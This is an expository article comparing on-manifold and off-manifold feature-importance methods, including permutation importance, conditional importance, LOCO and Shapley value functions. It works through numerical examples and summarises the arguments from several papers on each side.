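# Feature importance on and off the data manifold: testing a model at realistic inputs or at arbitrary feature combinations

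## What it means to test a model at realistic or unrealistic inputs

Measures of feature importance describe how much a predictive model relies on each of its inputs, or features, such as a patient's age, a borrower's income or the size of a building lot. A linear model has one coefficient for each feature, which shows that feature's influence. Tree ensembles and neural networks have no such coefficient, since a single feature may enter thousands of operations. Analysts therefore study these models by removing a feature and recording how the predictions change.

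Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, counted 26 methods based on that idea and found that three choices define each: how the method removes features, which model behaviour it then records (such as one prediction or the error over a whole data set), and how it turns the results into scores. The dispute over realistic and unrealistic inputs is about how to remove features.

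Removing a feature is difficult because most models need a value for every feature before they return a prediction, as *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) points out. A hospital cannot leave the blood-pressure field blank, so someone has to choose a value to fill it, and that choice affects the importance scores. The crudest option is a fixed baseline value, which can be arbitrary. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) show that with zero as the baseline, the credit a model's gender feature receives depends on whether the data set codes men or women as zero. Using the average is no safer for such a feature, because the average of a yes-or-no variable is a fraction that no record contains.

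The common alternative is to draw replacement values from the data and average the resulting predictions. The analyst can draw these values from the whole data set or only from records that resemble the case at hand in the features being kept. If a model uses both birth date and graduation date, and the analyst replaces only the birth date, drawing from the whole data set will eventually produce a record in which the person graduates before being born.

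### Impossible, improbable and unseen inputs

The data manifold is the region of feature combinations that the data-generating process produces. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) explain the term geometrically in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*. Suppose that d hidden causes generate n measured features with very little noise, where d is smaller than n. The data points then satisfy n − d equations and lie on a d-dimensional surface inside the n-dimensional space of conceivable combinations, so a point can move in only d independent directions and still look like data. Waist and hip measurements both follow body size, for example, so people cluster around a curve in the waist-hip plane and most of the plane is empty. Real data are noisier, and authors use "manifold" loosely for wherever data have appreciable density.

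Off-manifold evaluation replaces some features without regard to the values of the others, so it tests the model on inputs that combine feature values from different data points. Frye and colleagues give the example of a handwritten digit. They keep some of its pixels and fill in the rest from other images, and the results don't look like digits. On-manifold evaluation draws the replacement values conditional on the features that are kept, so the model receives only realistic inputs. Both terms describe how the inputs are generated, so an off-manifold procedure can still produce a realistic input by chance, and often will if the features are only weakly related.

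The phrase "off the manifold" covers three situations that call for different degrees of worry.

Some inputs are impossible. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2020) mentions a birth date that follows the graduation date, a patient whose systolic blood pressure (by definition the higher reading) is below the diastolic one, and a hospital record whose average blood oxygen is lower than its minimum. *Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2023) gives a simpler example. If one variable records whether a person has children and another records whether the first child is a boy, nobody can have both "no children" and "first child a boy". A prediction for such an input can't be right or wrong, because there is no outcome to compare it with.

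Other inputs are possible but unlikely. Examples from Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023) include the youngest defendant in a data set combined with the largest number of prior arrests, and a district of Boston with many large lots and high crime. A true answer exists for such inputs, but the model has had few or no similar cases to learn it from.

Unseen inputs are possible, and may be ordinary, but happen to be missing from the sample. With continuous features, nearly every new case is unseen, since no earlier applicant had exactly the same income, age and debt. Models are built to handle such cases, and accuracy on held-out data measures how well they do it. A combination's absence from the data set is therefore not, by itself, a reason to avoid testing the model on it.

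These cases are hard to tell apart in practice. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, remark that a test of the importance of pregnancy, in a model that also includes gender, would evaluate pregnant men as often as pregnant women. Whether that input is impossible or only rare depends on what the gender column records. Mase and colleagues note that methods exist for flagging unusual data points, but none reliably identifies where the support of a distribution ends, that is, where possible values stop. They therefore admit only combinations that somebody has observed, which excludes every impossible input but also excludes harmless unseen ones.

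The worrying cases all involve extrapolation, where a model makes a prediction at an input far from its training data. Hooker and Mentch consider two features with a strong positive dependence. No training record pairs a large value of one with a small value of the other, so a prediction for that pair depends mostly on the learning method. A decision tree, for instance, returns the average outcome of the training records in the same branch as the query, however far they are from it, and this average looks like any other prediction.

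### Shuffling one feature

The oldest of the popular methods is permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests. The analyst shuffles one column of the data set, leaves the other columns as they were, runs the model again, and notes how much its error has risen. Let the data set have N records, with features $x_i$ and outcome $y_i$ for record i; let f be the model and L the loss, such as squared error. Write $x_i^{\pi,j}$ for record i after the shuffle of feature j. Then

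$$\mathrm{PI}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[L\big(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big) - L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)\right].$$

Shuffling a feature's values across records preserves how often each value occurs but breaks its connection with the rest of the record, so the method is off-manifold. It is also easy to run because it needs no new model and has no settings to tune.

Conditional importance uses the same formula with a different replacement. For each record the analyst draws a new value of feature j from its distribution given all the other features of that record:

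$$\mathrm{CI}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[L\big(y_i, f(x_i^{c,j})\big) - L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)\right], \qquad x_{ij}^{c,j} \sim X_j \mid X_{-j} = x_{i,-j}.$$

Here $X_{-j}$ stands for every feature except $j$. A 25-year-old woman's record may be given another number of children that is plausible for her age, but it will not be given seven grandchildren.

Drop-and-refit importance, which the literature knows as LOCO (leave one covariate out), avoids the filling-in altogether. The analyst trains a new model $f^{-j}$ without feature j and compares errors:

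$$\mathrm{DR}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[L\big(y_i, f^{-j}(x_{i,-j})\big) - L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)\right].$$

Retraining a model without a feature avoids testing it at unrealistic inputs, but it means comparing two models, and the new one may have learned to get the same information from other features. The result measures how well a model can predict without the feature, and is less direct evidence of how the original model uses it.

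For a linear model, the three measures have an exact or nearly exact relationship. Hooker and Mentch show that under squared error, with features that depend on one another linearly, permutation importance is on average twice the squared coefficient times the feature's variance. Conditional importance uses only the variance that remains once the other features are known, and drop-and-refit importance is about half the conditional importance. If the other features predict a feature well, little of its variance remains, so its conditional importance is small even if its coefficient is large, while its permutation importance is not reduced. If the features are independent, knowing the others removes no variance, and permutation and conditional importance agree.

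### The Shapley value and its two value functions

The measures above score a feature over a whole data set. To explain a single prediction, such as one applicant's refused loan, many analysts use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the earnings of a team among its members. Chen and colleagues imagine a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up for work. Let the employees arrive one at a time, note how much profit each arrival adds, and average each person's additions over all the orders in which the staff could arrive. That average is the person's Shapley value. For a team of n players it is

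$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,n\}\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

S is a coalition, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the amount it earns by itself. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before player i.

To apply the rule to a prediction, one treats features as players. A coalition becomes the set of features whose values the analyst keeps, while the rest count as unknown. But a model does not come with a profit figure for every coalition, any more than it comes with a way to leave fields blank. The analyst has to supply a value function, a rule that assigns a predicted value to each coalition, and this is where the two approaches part. Let x be the case to explain and $x_S$ its values on the coalition. The off-manifold value function is

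$$v_{\text{off}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X'_{\text{rest}})\big],$$

where $X'$ is a draw from the data that takes no account of $x_S$. The on-manifold value function is

$$v_{\text{on}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

Both formulas can be applied to a table of data. To get the off-manifold value, the analyst overwrites the columns in S with the case's values in every row, runs the model, and averages the predictions. To get the on-manifold value, the analyst keeps only the rows that match the case on every feature in S and averages the model's predictions over them. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes the conditional expectation this way. Matching rows seldom exist when features are continuous, so the analyst must estimate the conditional distribution by other means, which is difficult.

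Both value functions return the prediction f(x) when the coalition contains every feature, and the average prediction over the data when it is empty. Shapley values add up to the difference between these two numbers, so both approaches divide the same total and can disagree only about each feature's share. The value functions also agree for every coalition when the features are independent, because $x_S$ then carries no information about the remaining features, and drawing them with or without regard to $x_S$ gives the same distribution. Only independence guarantees agreement for every model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) makes the stronger claim that the value functions agree only under independence, but they also agree for a constant model even when the features are dependent.

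Off-manifold Shapley values are also called marginal, interventional or random baseline Shapley values, and on-manifold ones are also called conditional, observational or conditional expectations Shapley values. The terms "interventional" and "observational" come from the study of causation. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) explains the analogy. Observing that a feature has a certain value changes what one should expect of related features, but setting the feature to that value by hand does not. The intervention here is only on the model's input, so typing a higher income into a credit model does not change the person's actual income.

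Some of the confusion in this vocabulary dates back to a 2017 paper by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, which introduced SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley explanations. As Chen and colleagues recount, the paper defined the value of a coalition by the conditional expectation, but suggested substituting the marginal expectation because the conditional one was hard to compute. Users could therefore read the definition of one quantity and receive estimates of the other.

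The off-manifold value function above draws all the absent features together from a single row, which preserves the relations among them and breaks only their relation to the kept features. The most extreme form of splicing draws each absent feature separately from its own column, so the relations among the absent features can break too. Chen and colleagues call this the product of marginals; *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) calls it "joint-marginal" and notes that it makes the off-manifold problem worse. For example, if birth date and graduation date are both absent, separate draws may put graduation before birth, whereas a draw from a single row keeps them in the right order.

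### A worked example

In a simple example, two features are each 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and they agree in 90% of cases. Out of 100 typical records, 45 are (1,1), 45 are (0,0), 5 are (1,0) and 5 are (0,1). The model, f = x₁, returns the first feature and ignores the second. We want to explain its prediction for the input (1,1), which is 1. The average prediction over the data is 0.5, so the difference to divide between the features is 0.5.

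Three of the four coalitions have the same value off-manifold and on-manifold. The value is 0.5 when neither feature is kept, and 1 when x₁ is kept, with or without x₂, because the model's output depends only on x₁. The two methods differ on the coalition that keeps x₂ = 1 and treats x₁ as unknown. Off-manifold, x₁ comes from all hundred records, of which 50 have x₁ = 1, so the value is 0.5. On-manifold, x₁ comes only from the 50 records with x₂ = 1, of which 45 have x₁ = 1, so the value is 0.9.

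| Features kept | Off-manifold value | On-manifold value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Two features can be added in two orders, and a feature's Shapley value is the average of what it adds in each. Off-manifold, x₁ adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 in either order, so its Shapley value is 0.5, and x₂ adds nothing in either order, so its value is 0. On-manifold, x₁ adds 0.5 if it comes first but only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 if it comes second, which averages to 0.3. The second feature, x₂, adds 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, which averages to 0.2, so it receives two fifths of the credit even though the model doesn't use it.

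For a linear model, a feature's off-manifold Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from its average, as a two-feature calculation in *RelShap* (2026) illustrates. Here the coefficients are 1 and 0, and both distances are 0.5. The formula does not include correlation, so the off-manifold values would be the same however often the two features agreed.

On-manifold values do depend on how often the two features agree. If they agree in a fraction a of cases, x₁ receives 0.75 − a/2 and x₂ receives a/2 − 0.25. At a = 0.5 the features are independent, and the on-manifold values are 0.5 and 0, the same as the off-manifold ones. At a = 1, the example that Janzing and colleagues use, each feature determines the other, so both receive 0.25 even though the model uses only x₁.

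Whenever the off-manifold calculation keeps one feature and replaces the other, the two features disagree in 50% of queries, compared with 10% of records in the data. At 90% agreement, the calculation therefore puts too much weight on combinations that are improbable but real. If the features always agreed, those combinations would be impossible. In a small sample, a possible combination may also be missing by chance. A set of 20 records drawn at the 90% rate has about a 36% chance of containing no (1,0), and an analyst who had only that sample could not tell whether (1,0) was impossible or had just failed to turn up.

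The column-shuffling measures give different results for the same model. Suppose the outcome equals x₁ exactly, so that the model makes no errors, and we use squared error. Shuffling x₁ changes its value half the time, which raises the mean squared error to 0.5. Redrawing x₁ given x₂ changes it only 18% of the time, which raises the error to 0.18. Refitting without x₁ gives a model that predicts 0.9 or 0.1 from x₂, with an error of 0.09. All three measures give x₂ a score of zero. An on-manifold method can therefore assign importance to an unused feature only if it also measures what the feature reveals while others are missing. Conditional importance never does this, because it redraws x₂ with x₁ still in place.

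In the example, we know both the model's formula and the joint distribution of the features. We can therefore be sure that the model outputs 1 at the input (1,0), however rare that input is, and we can easily obtain the figure of 0.9. An analyst with a real model and a real sample has neither advantage and must choose between two approaches. Filling in features independently means relying on predictions at combinations the model may not have been trained on. Filling them in realistically means estimating how the features depend on one another. For Shapley values, this requires a conditional distribution for every coalition, and ten features already have 1,024 coalitions. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) describes the same trade-off between implausible data points and heavier computation. Users may still have to choose when they rely on existing software. According to *Semiparametric Inference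 for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), the package xplainfi offers both a marginal and a conditional version of SAGE, a Shapley measure of importance over a whole data set.

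## Mathematical arguments for realistic inputs

Frye and colleagues doubt that the formula in the worked example, f = x₁, is enough to show that x₂ deserves no credit. When features depend strongly on one another, many formulas make the same predictions on every realistic input, and which one a learning algorithm finds can be an accident of training. Two of their arguments for on-manifold Shapley values start from this observation. A third concerns what the values measure when a model predicts as well as the data allow.

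### Different formulas, same predictions

Suppose the features obey a constraint, a rule that holds for every record the data-generating process can produce. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, where a person with the marital status "never married" cannot have the household relationship "husband". Suppose also that one model predicts a high income for husbands, and another predicts a high income for husbands whose marital status is anything except "never married". Only the second model's formula includes marital status, but both models make the same prediction for everyone in the data. They differ only for never-married husbands, which off-manifold evaluation creates when it combines "husband" from one record with "never married" from another.

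The general form of such a constraint is Ψ(x) = 0. Adding a multiple of Ψ(x) to one of the model's inputs changes the model's formula but not its predictions on the data, where Ψ(x) is zero. With n features and n − d constraints, Frye and colleagues count n(n − d) independent ways of doing this. There are more, because the multiplier can be any function of the features, not just a constant.

The on-manifold value function averages predictions over realistic inputs only. If two models agree on all of those inputs, every coalition has the same value under both, so their Shapley values are the same. The off-manifold value function also includes splices, which combine feature values from different inputs. Splices generally break the constraints that realistic inputs satisfy, and where they do, the two models can differ by any amount.

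The smallest example has two features that are each 1 half the time and always agree, so the constraint is x₁ − x₂ = 0. The models f = x₁ and g = x₂ return the same prediction for (0,0) and for (1,1), and no other input ever occurs. For the input (1,1), the coalitions have these values:

| Features kept | f, off-manifold | g, off-manifold | f and g, on-manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
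| x₁ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The off-manifold Shapley values are (0.5, 0) for f and (0, 0.5) for g. The on-manifold values are (0.25, 0.25) for both models, because the first feature in an order determines the prediction, and each feature is first in half of the orders.

These two models are the simplest members of a large family. For any number t, the model (1 − t)x₁ + t·x₂ makes the same predictions on the data, and its off-manifold values are 0.5(1 − t) for x₁ and 0.5t for x₂. At t = 3 they are −1 and 1.5, so x₁ appears to pull the prediction down. The on-manifold values are both 0.25 for every t.

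Held-out data cannot distinguish between models that agree on the data manifold and differ only off it. In a simulation in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), several models match the true function on the manifold but not elsewhere, and all have zero test error. An off-manifold explanation therefore depends partly on model behaviour that tests on realistic data cannot check.

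The argument assumes that this behaviour does not matter, which is reasonable only while the model keeps receiving inputs like its training data. Suppose x₁ and x₂ come from two sensors in a cold store, and the sensors always agreed in the training data. The second sensor then breaks and reports only 0. Model f still works as before, but g now returns 0 whatever the temperature. The off-manifold values already showed that g relied entirely on the second sensor, but the on-manifold values from the original data could not show this because they were the same for both models. Recomputing the on-manifold values would distinguish the models only after the new data had come in.

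However, off-manifold values are a rough guide to such failures, because they average over all the splices that can be made from the data, and a broken sensor produces only some of them. Frye and colleagues also object that evaluating a complex model on splices is not a controlled study of its formula. Training does little to constrain a neural network's output at combinations absent from the training data, so the average can mix reliance on a feature with erratic behaviour.

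### Models that nearly agree

Real features seldom obey exact constraints, and separately trained models seldom agree exactly. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, showed that the argument survives in an approximate form. For any two models f and g, the on-manifold Shapley values satisfy

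$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[(\phi_i^{\text{on}}(f)-\phi_i^{\text{on}}(g))^2\big]} \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-g(X))^2\big]}.$$

The left side is the typical difference between the two models' explanations, taking all the features together, and the right side is the typical difference between their predictions on real data. If the predictions are close, the explanations must be close too.

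Off-manifold values have no such guarantee. Miroshnikov and colleagues proved that two models' explanations can differ by an arbitrarily large amount relative to the difference in their predictions. Roughly, this happens when spliced inputs fall in some regions arbitrarily more often than real data do.

In one of their examples, two features measure the same quantity, which has a standard deviation of 1, and each adds its own error, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The model is f = 10(x₁ − x₂). The shared quantity cancels, so the output has a standard deviation of only about 0.14. The off-manifold Shapley values are 10x₁ and −10x₂. Each has a standard deviation of about 10, so the nearly constant output is split into two large contributions that almost cancel. By the inequality above, with a constant model as g, the on-manifold values can't typically exceed 0.14.

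The large values describe the formula correctly, since its coefficients are 10 and −10. If one instrument drifted by 0.5 after deployment, the output would change by 5. Whether an explanation should reflect this sensitivity depends on whether such drift can happen. Miroshnikov and colleagues are more concerned about organisations that regularly retrain their models, because retraining may change off-manifold explanations even when it barely changes the predictions. Still, they let the choice of value function depend on the application.

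*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* extends the analysis beyond Shapley values to other methods that score features by removing them. It distinguishes weak implementation invariance, where models that agree at every possible input receive the same scores, from strong implementation invariance, where the models need to agree only on the data manifold. All removal-based methods have the weak property, but of the paper's three removal rules (a fixed baseline, off-manifold replacement and on-manifold replacement), only on-manifold replacement guarantees the strong one.

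The paper also tests two logistic regression models with coefficients (5, 0, 3, 1) and (0, 5, 3, 1). When the first two features were identical, the models had almost the same on-manifold Shapley values, but their off-manifold values could be far apart. This advantage of on-manifold values shrank as the correlation between the two features fell, because the models' predictions then differed more often on the data itself.

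Despite this stability across models, on-manifold values can be less stable across inputs. When an analyst moves from one applicant to a similar one, an off-manifold calculation changes only the kept values. An on-manifold calculation also changes the distribution of the replacements, which can shift quickly if the features depend strongly on one another. According to *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, an off-manifold coalition value changes by at most L times the distance between the two inputs, where L limits how steeply the model's output can change. The on-manifold limit is L + 2BM times the distance, where B limits the size of the output and M measures how fast the conditional distribution changes.

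For two standardised Gaussian features, the paper's formula gives M ≈ 1.5 at a correlation of 0.9 and M ≈ 5 at 0.99. These are worst-case limits. The changes in the paper's simulation stayed well below them but were still larger for on-manifold values than for off-manifold ones. On-manifold values may therefore differ more between two similar applicants than off-manifold values do, even though they differ less between two similar models.

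### Sensitive attributes

The second argument applies the first to attributes such as sex. If other columns reveal a person's sex, a model can treat men and women differently without using sex in its formula, much as g = x₂ reproduces the predictions of f = x₁. The model's off-manifold value for sex is then zero. Frye and colleagues compared two models that agreed on 98.5% of the records in census income data. The models had similar on-manifold values for sex but very different off-manifold values, one of which was zero. They consider this a serious fault in the off-manifold approach, because models that behave alike on the data have the same bias.

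The experiment does not quite meet the conditions of the proof, which requires identical predictions. The two models disagreed in 1.5% of cases, which would be more than 700 of the 49,000 people in the data set. That figure presumably refers to the predicted class, an income above or below $50,000, whereas the Shapley values divide up a predicted probability. Two models can put a person in the same class with different probabilities. Part of the gap between the off-manifold values may therefore reflect a real difference in how the models treat people in the data, although the similar on-manifold values suggest that this difference was small.

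The finding shows that a zero off-manifold value is poor evidence that a model treats men and women alike. A positive on-manifold value is also ambiguous, because a feature can have one even if the model doesn't use it. An auditor who mainly wants to know whether outcomes differ by sex can compare the predictions for men and women without using an importance score.

### What the values of an accurate model measure

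The third argument concerns a classifier that returns a probability for each possible outcome y. A perfect classifier, in the sense needed here, does not foresee every outcome. It returns the true probability p(y | x), so if 70% of borrowers with certain features repay their loans, it returns 0.7 for each of them. Put this model into the on-manifold value function, and write $x_R$ for the features outside the coalition S:

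$$v_{\text{on}}(S) = \int p(x_R \mid x_S)\, p(y \mid x_S, x_R)\, dx_R = \int p(y, x_R \mid x_S)\, dx_R = p(y \mid x_S).$$

The first expression averages the model's predictions over realistic values of the missing features. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the joint probability of the outcome and the missing features, and integrating over the missing features leaves only the probability of the outcome. The value of a coalition is therefore the best possible forecast from the features in it. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in that forecast when the feature becomes known.

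In the earlier example with 90% agreement, the outcome equals x₁. The on-manifold value of keeping x₂ = 1 was 0.9, which is the probability that the outcome is 1 given x₂ = 1. The off-manifold value was 0.5, which is a worse forecast because it leaves out the information x₂ gives about x₁. Miroshnikov and colleagues similarly prove that if a numerical outcome is f(X) plus noise that is independent of the features, the on-manifold explanation of the model is also the explanation of the outcome.

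No real model is perfect, so it matters how the result degrades. For an imperfect model $f_y$, subtracting the two values gives

$$v_{\text{on}}(S) - p(y \mid x_S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f_y(X) - p(y \mid X) \,\big|\, X_S = x_S\big].$$

The error in a coalition's value is the model's average error over the records that match the case on the kept features. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a model can be somewhat wrong about individual records and still give nearly correct coalition values.

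Systematic errors do not cancel. Suppose the outcome still equals x₁, but the model is g = x₂, which is right 90% of the time. For the input (1,1), the model's on-manifold Shapley values are 0.2 for x₁ and 0.3 for x₂. For the outcome itself, they are 0.3 and 0.2, so the model's values rank the two features in the wrong order even though the model is fairly accurate. On-manifold values always measure how well the features forecast the model's output, and they apply to the real outcome only as far as the model matches it.

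Frye and colleagues checked the result on data about drug consumption. They trained a random forest on ten yes-or-no features, such as whether a person had used ecstasy or mushrooms, to predict whether that person had ever taken LSD. The forest was right in 82.2% of test cases, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common answer. Ten yes-or-no features allow only 1,024 combinations, so they could compute on-manifold values by drawing real records that matched the kept features.

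They then trained a separate forest for each of the 2¹⁰ coalitions and used its accuracy as the coalition's value. This amounts to averaging drop-and-refit importance over every set of the other features. They measured accuracy as the average probability that a forest assigns to the true answer, so a perfect forest for the coalition S would score the average of p(y | x_S), the quantity in the derivation.

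The importance scores from the retrained forests agreed with the on-manifold values of the single original forest. Path-dependent Tree SHAP, a fast algorithm for models built from decision trees, did not match them. When a tree splits on a missing feature, this algorithm follows both branches and weights each by the number of training records that took it, which imitates conditioning on the kept features. Its scores roughly followed the off-manifold values, but were larger for the most predictive feature and somewhat smaller for the others. Frye and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to the order of the splits, because trees tend to split on the most predictive features first and the algorithm gives higher scores to features that appear early.

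Retraining is a good check because it doesn't depend on how any one model behaves at spliced inputs, but it becomes impractical as features are added. Twenty features would require more than a million models, one for each subset. The data also made this an easy test of the theory, since there were only a few binary features and the conditional distribution could be estimated directly. For harder data, Frye and colleagues offer two methods, one that models this distribution and one that learns the value function directly. The agreement with retraining is evidence about which features predict LSD use, but it provides little evidence about how the original forest combines them.

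### Whether accuracy carries over to permuted inputs

A more recent argument concerns what a model's accuracy on real data implies about its accuracy elsewhere. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo et al., 2026) studies the error in estimates of feature importance. It assumes that the model's loss on real data approaches the lowest possible loss as the training set grows. The analysis of conditional and drop-and-refit importance needs no assumption about which combinations of features occur. The analysis of permutation importance and the off-manifold version of SAGE also requires a condition called support positivity. With every feature scaled from 0 to 1, the probability density of the data must lie between two positive constants at every combination of values, so no part of the space can be empty or nearly empty.

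A short calculation shows why the condition helps. Let p be the density of the data, q the density of the permuted inputs, and e(x) the difference between the model's prediction and the ideal one at x. Then

$$\int e(x)^2\, q(x)\, dx = \int e(x)^2\, \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\, p(x)\, dx \;\le\; \max_x \frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \int e(x)^2\, p(x)\, dx.$$

The last integral is the model's error on real data. If q/p is bounded, the error on permuted inputs shrinks along with it. If permutation produces inputs where the data have zero density, q/p is unbounded, and a model with no error on the data can have arbitrarily large error on the permuted inputs.

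In the two-feature example, shuffling one feature puts a quarter of the inputs at (1,0). At 90% agreement, 5% of real records are there, so shuffling makes that combination five times as common, and the mean squared error on shuffled inputs is at most five times the error on real data. The factor rises to 50 at 99% agreement and 500 at 99.9%. At perfect agreement, no finite factor bounds the error. The guarantee therefore weakens steadily as the features become more dependent, even while every combination is still possible.

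Paillard and colleagues call support positivity a strong assumption because it limits how closely features can depend on one another. A single constraint, like the one between marital status and household relationship, violates it. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, for accuracy on permuted inputs. If the true relationship is linear and the analyst fits a linear model to moderately correlated data, accurate coefficients give accurate predictions even at combinations that never occurred. The analyst can't, however, confirm from the data that the relationship stays linear at those combinations. When two features are identical, even a linear regression can't separate their coefficients.

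The paper's experiments show little about how much harm a violation does in practice, because the features in its main simulated data sets are independent or only mildly correlated (about 0.3). Conditional importance also has a weakness, which Paillard and colleagues include in their analysis, in that any error in the estimated conditional distribution carries over into the importance estimate.

The assumption of support positivity comes from Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), who used it in *MDA for random forests* to study permutation importance as the sample grows. They found that the measure converges to a sum of three terms. Two are related to Sobol indices, which measure how much of the outcome's variance a feature accounts for. The third grows with the dependence among the features. They conclude that permutation importance is the wrong quantity for detecting influential features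 when features are dependent, even if the data cover every combination.

The worked example shows the same problem. The model f = x₁ is exactly right at all four combinations, so extrapolation causes no error. At 90% agreement, the permutation score for x₁ is still 0.5, more than five times the 0.09 that a model loses when it is refitted without x₁.

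## Arguments for arbitrary feature combinations

The choice between 0.5 and 0.09 as the score for x₁ depends on whether importance should describe the existing model or how well a new one could do without x₁. Defenders of off-manifold evaluation want to describe the existing model. Some argue from causation, others from the principle that a feature the model doesn't use should get no credit.

### Setting the inputs of a program

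Janzing and colleagues start from the difference between observing a value and setting it. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(X₁ = x₁) means that someone sets X₁ to x₁, whatever value it would otherwise have had. Suppose a hidden cause Z influences three variables, X₁, X₂ and X₃, which together determine an outcome Y. Anyone who observes a high X₁ learns something about Z, and should therefore expect different values of X₂ and X₃ as well. Setting X₁ to a high value gives no information about Z, and X₂ and X₃ keep their usual distribution. The expected outcome after the intervention is therefore

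$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_1 = x_1)] = \int \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x_1, x_2, x_3]\; p(x_2, x_3)\; dx_2\, dx_3.$$

Ordinary conditioning replaces p(x₂, x₃) with p(x₂, x₃ | x₁), which mixes the effect of X₁ with the effects of variables associated with it.

To apply this to a model, Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's true features, such as a borrower's income, from the inputs of the program, such as the number in the income field. The two normally agree. An analyst who overwrites the income field cuts that link for one field and leaves the others connected to their borrowers. The true features may influence one another in any way, but the inputs influence only the output. Overwriting the fields in a coalition S therefore leaves the remaining fields with their ordinary joint distribution, so that

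$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X'_{\text{rest}})\big] = v_{\text{off}}(S).$$

Here Y is the program's output, such as a credit score, not whether the borrower repays. On this view, the off-manifold value is the exact result of an experiment on the program, and unrealistic records are part of that experiment. Similarly, an engineer can find out what a thermostat responds to by warming its sensor by hand, even though the house would never produce a warm sensor in a cold room.

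For this argument, the analyst only has to know that the inputs cause the output, not whether income affects debt or debt affects income. Janzing and colleagues therefore think that the marginal expectation, which SHAP used only as an approximation of the conditional expectation, is the right quantity. They wrote partly to discourage others from changing the software to estimate the conditional expectation more accurately.

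The argument also favours drawing the replacement values together from one row, since the intervention leaves the remaining fields alone. Quantitative Input Influence, an earlier method that Janzing and colleagues credit with the same causal idea, draws each absent feature separately. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this can change even the total that the Shapley values divide among the features. For example, suppose a model multiplies two features that always agree and are each 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Its average prediction over the data is 0.5. With separate draws, both features are 1 only a quarter of the time, so the average is 0.25. The Shapley values for the input (1,1) then add up to 0.75 instead of 0.5.

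Causal reasoning leads to the off-manifold value function only if the intervention is on the model's inputs. According to *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Heskes and colleagues (2020) also use the do-operator but don't separate these inputs from the true features. Their interventions change features in the world, where changing one can alter another.

In the example with 90% agreement, suppose x₁ causes x₂, nothing else links them, and the model is f = x₂. Setting x₁ to 1 in the world makes x₂ equal to 1 in 90% of cases, so the coalition that contains only x₁ has a value of 0.9. The Shapley value of x₁ is then 0.2, although the model doesn't use it. Typing 1 into the model's x₁ field has no effect on the output, which gives a Shapley value of 0. Both calculations are causal. The off-manifold one is right for learning how the program works, but it can't predict how a borrower's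 score would respond to a real change in circumstances, because other features might change too.

### Credit for unused features

Sundararajan and Najmi defend a similar position with axioms, which are conditions that any reasonable score should meet. They call feature i a dummy if changing it never changes the model's output:

$$f(x_i, x_{\text{rest}}) = f(x_i', x_{\text{rest}}) \quad \text{for all } x_i,\, x_i' \text{ and } x_{\text{rest}}.$$

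Their dummy axiom requires every such feature to have a score of zero. On-manifold Shapley values violate it, as the worked example with f = x₁ already showed. Sundararajan and Najmi give a more extreme case, in which the model is f = y² and ε is a tiny probability:

| Probability | x | y | f = y² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| (1 − ε)/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1 − ε)/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

For the input (5,5), the prediction is 25 and the average prediction is about 2.5, which leaves 22.5 to divide between x and y. Only one kind of record has x = 5, so knowing that x = 5 determines the prediction. On-manifold, the coalition that contains only x therefore has the value 25, as does the coalition that contains only y, and each feature receives 11.25. Off-manifold, keeping x = 5 and replacing y gives an average of 2.5, so x receives nothing and y receives the full 22.5. The on-manifold method gives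 x half the credit even though the model doesn't use x and x equals 1 in nearly every record.

Off-manifold values always satisfy the dummy axiom. If the model doesn't use feature i, replacing that feature's value doesn't change the model's output. Hence $v_{\text{off}}(S \cup \{i\}) = v_{\text{off}}(S)$ for every coalition S, and every term in the Shapley formula for i is zero.

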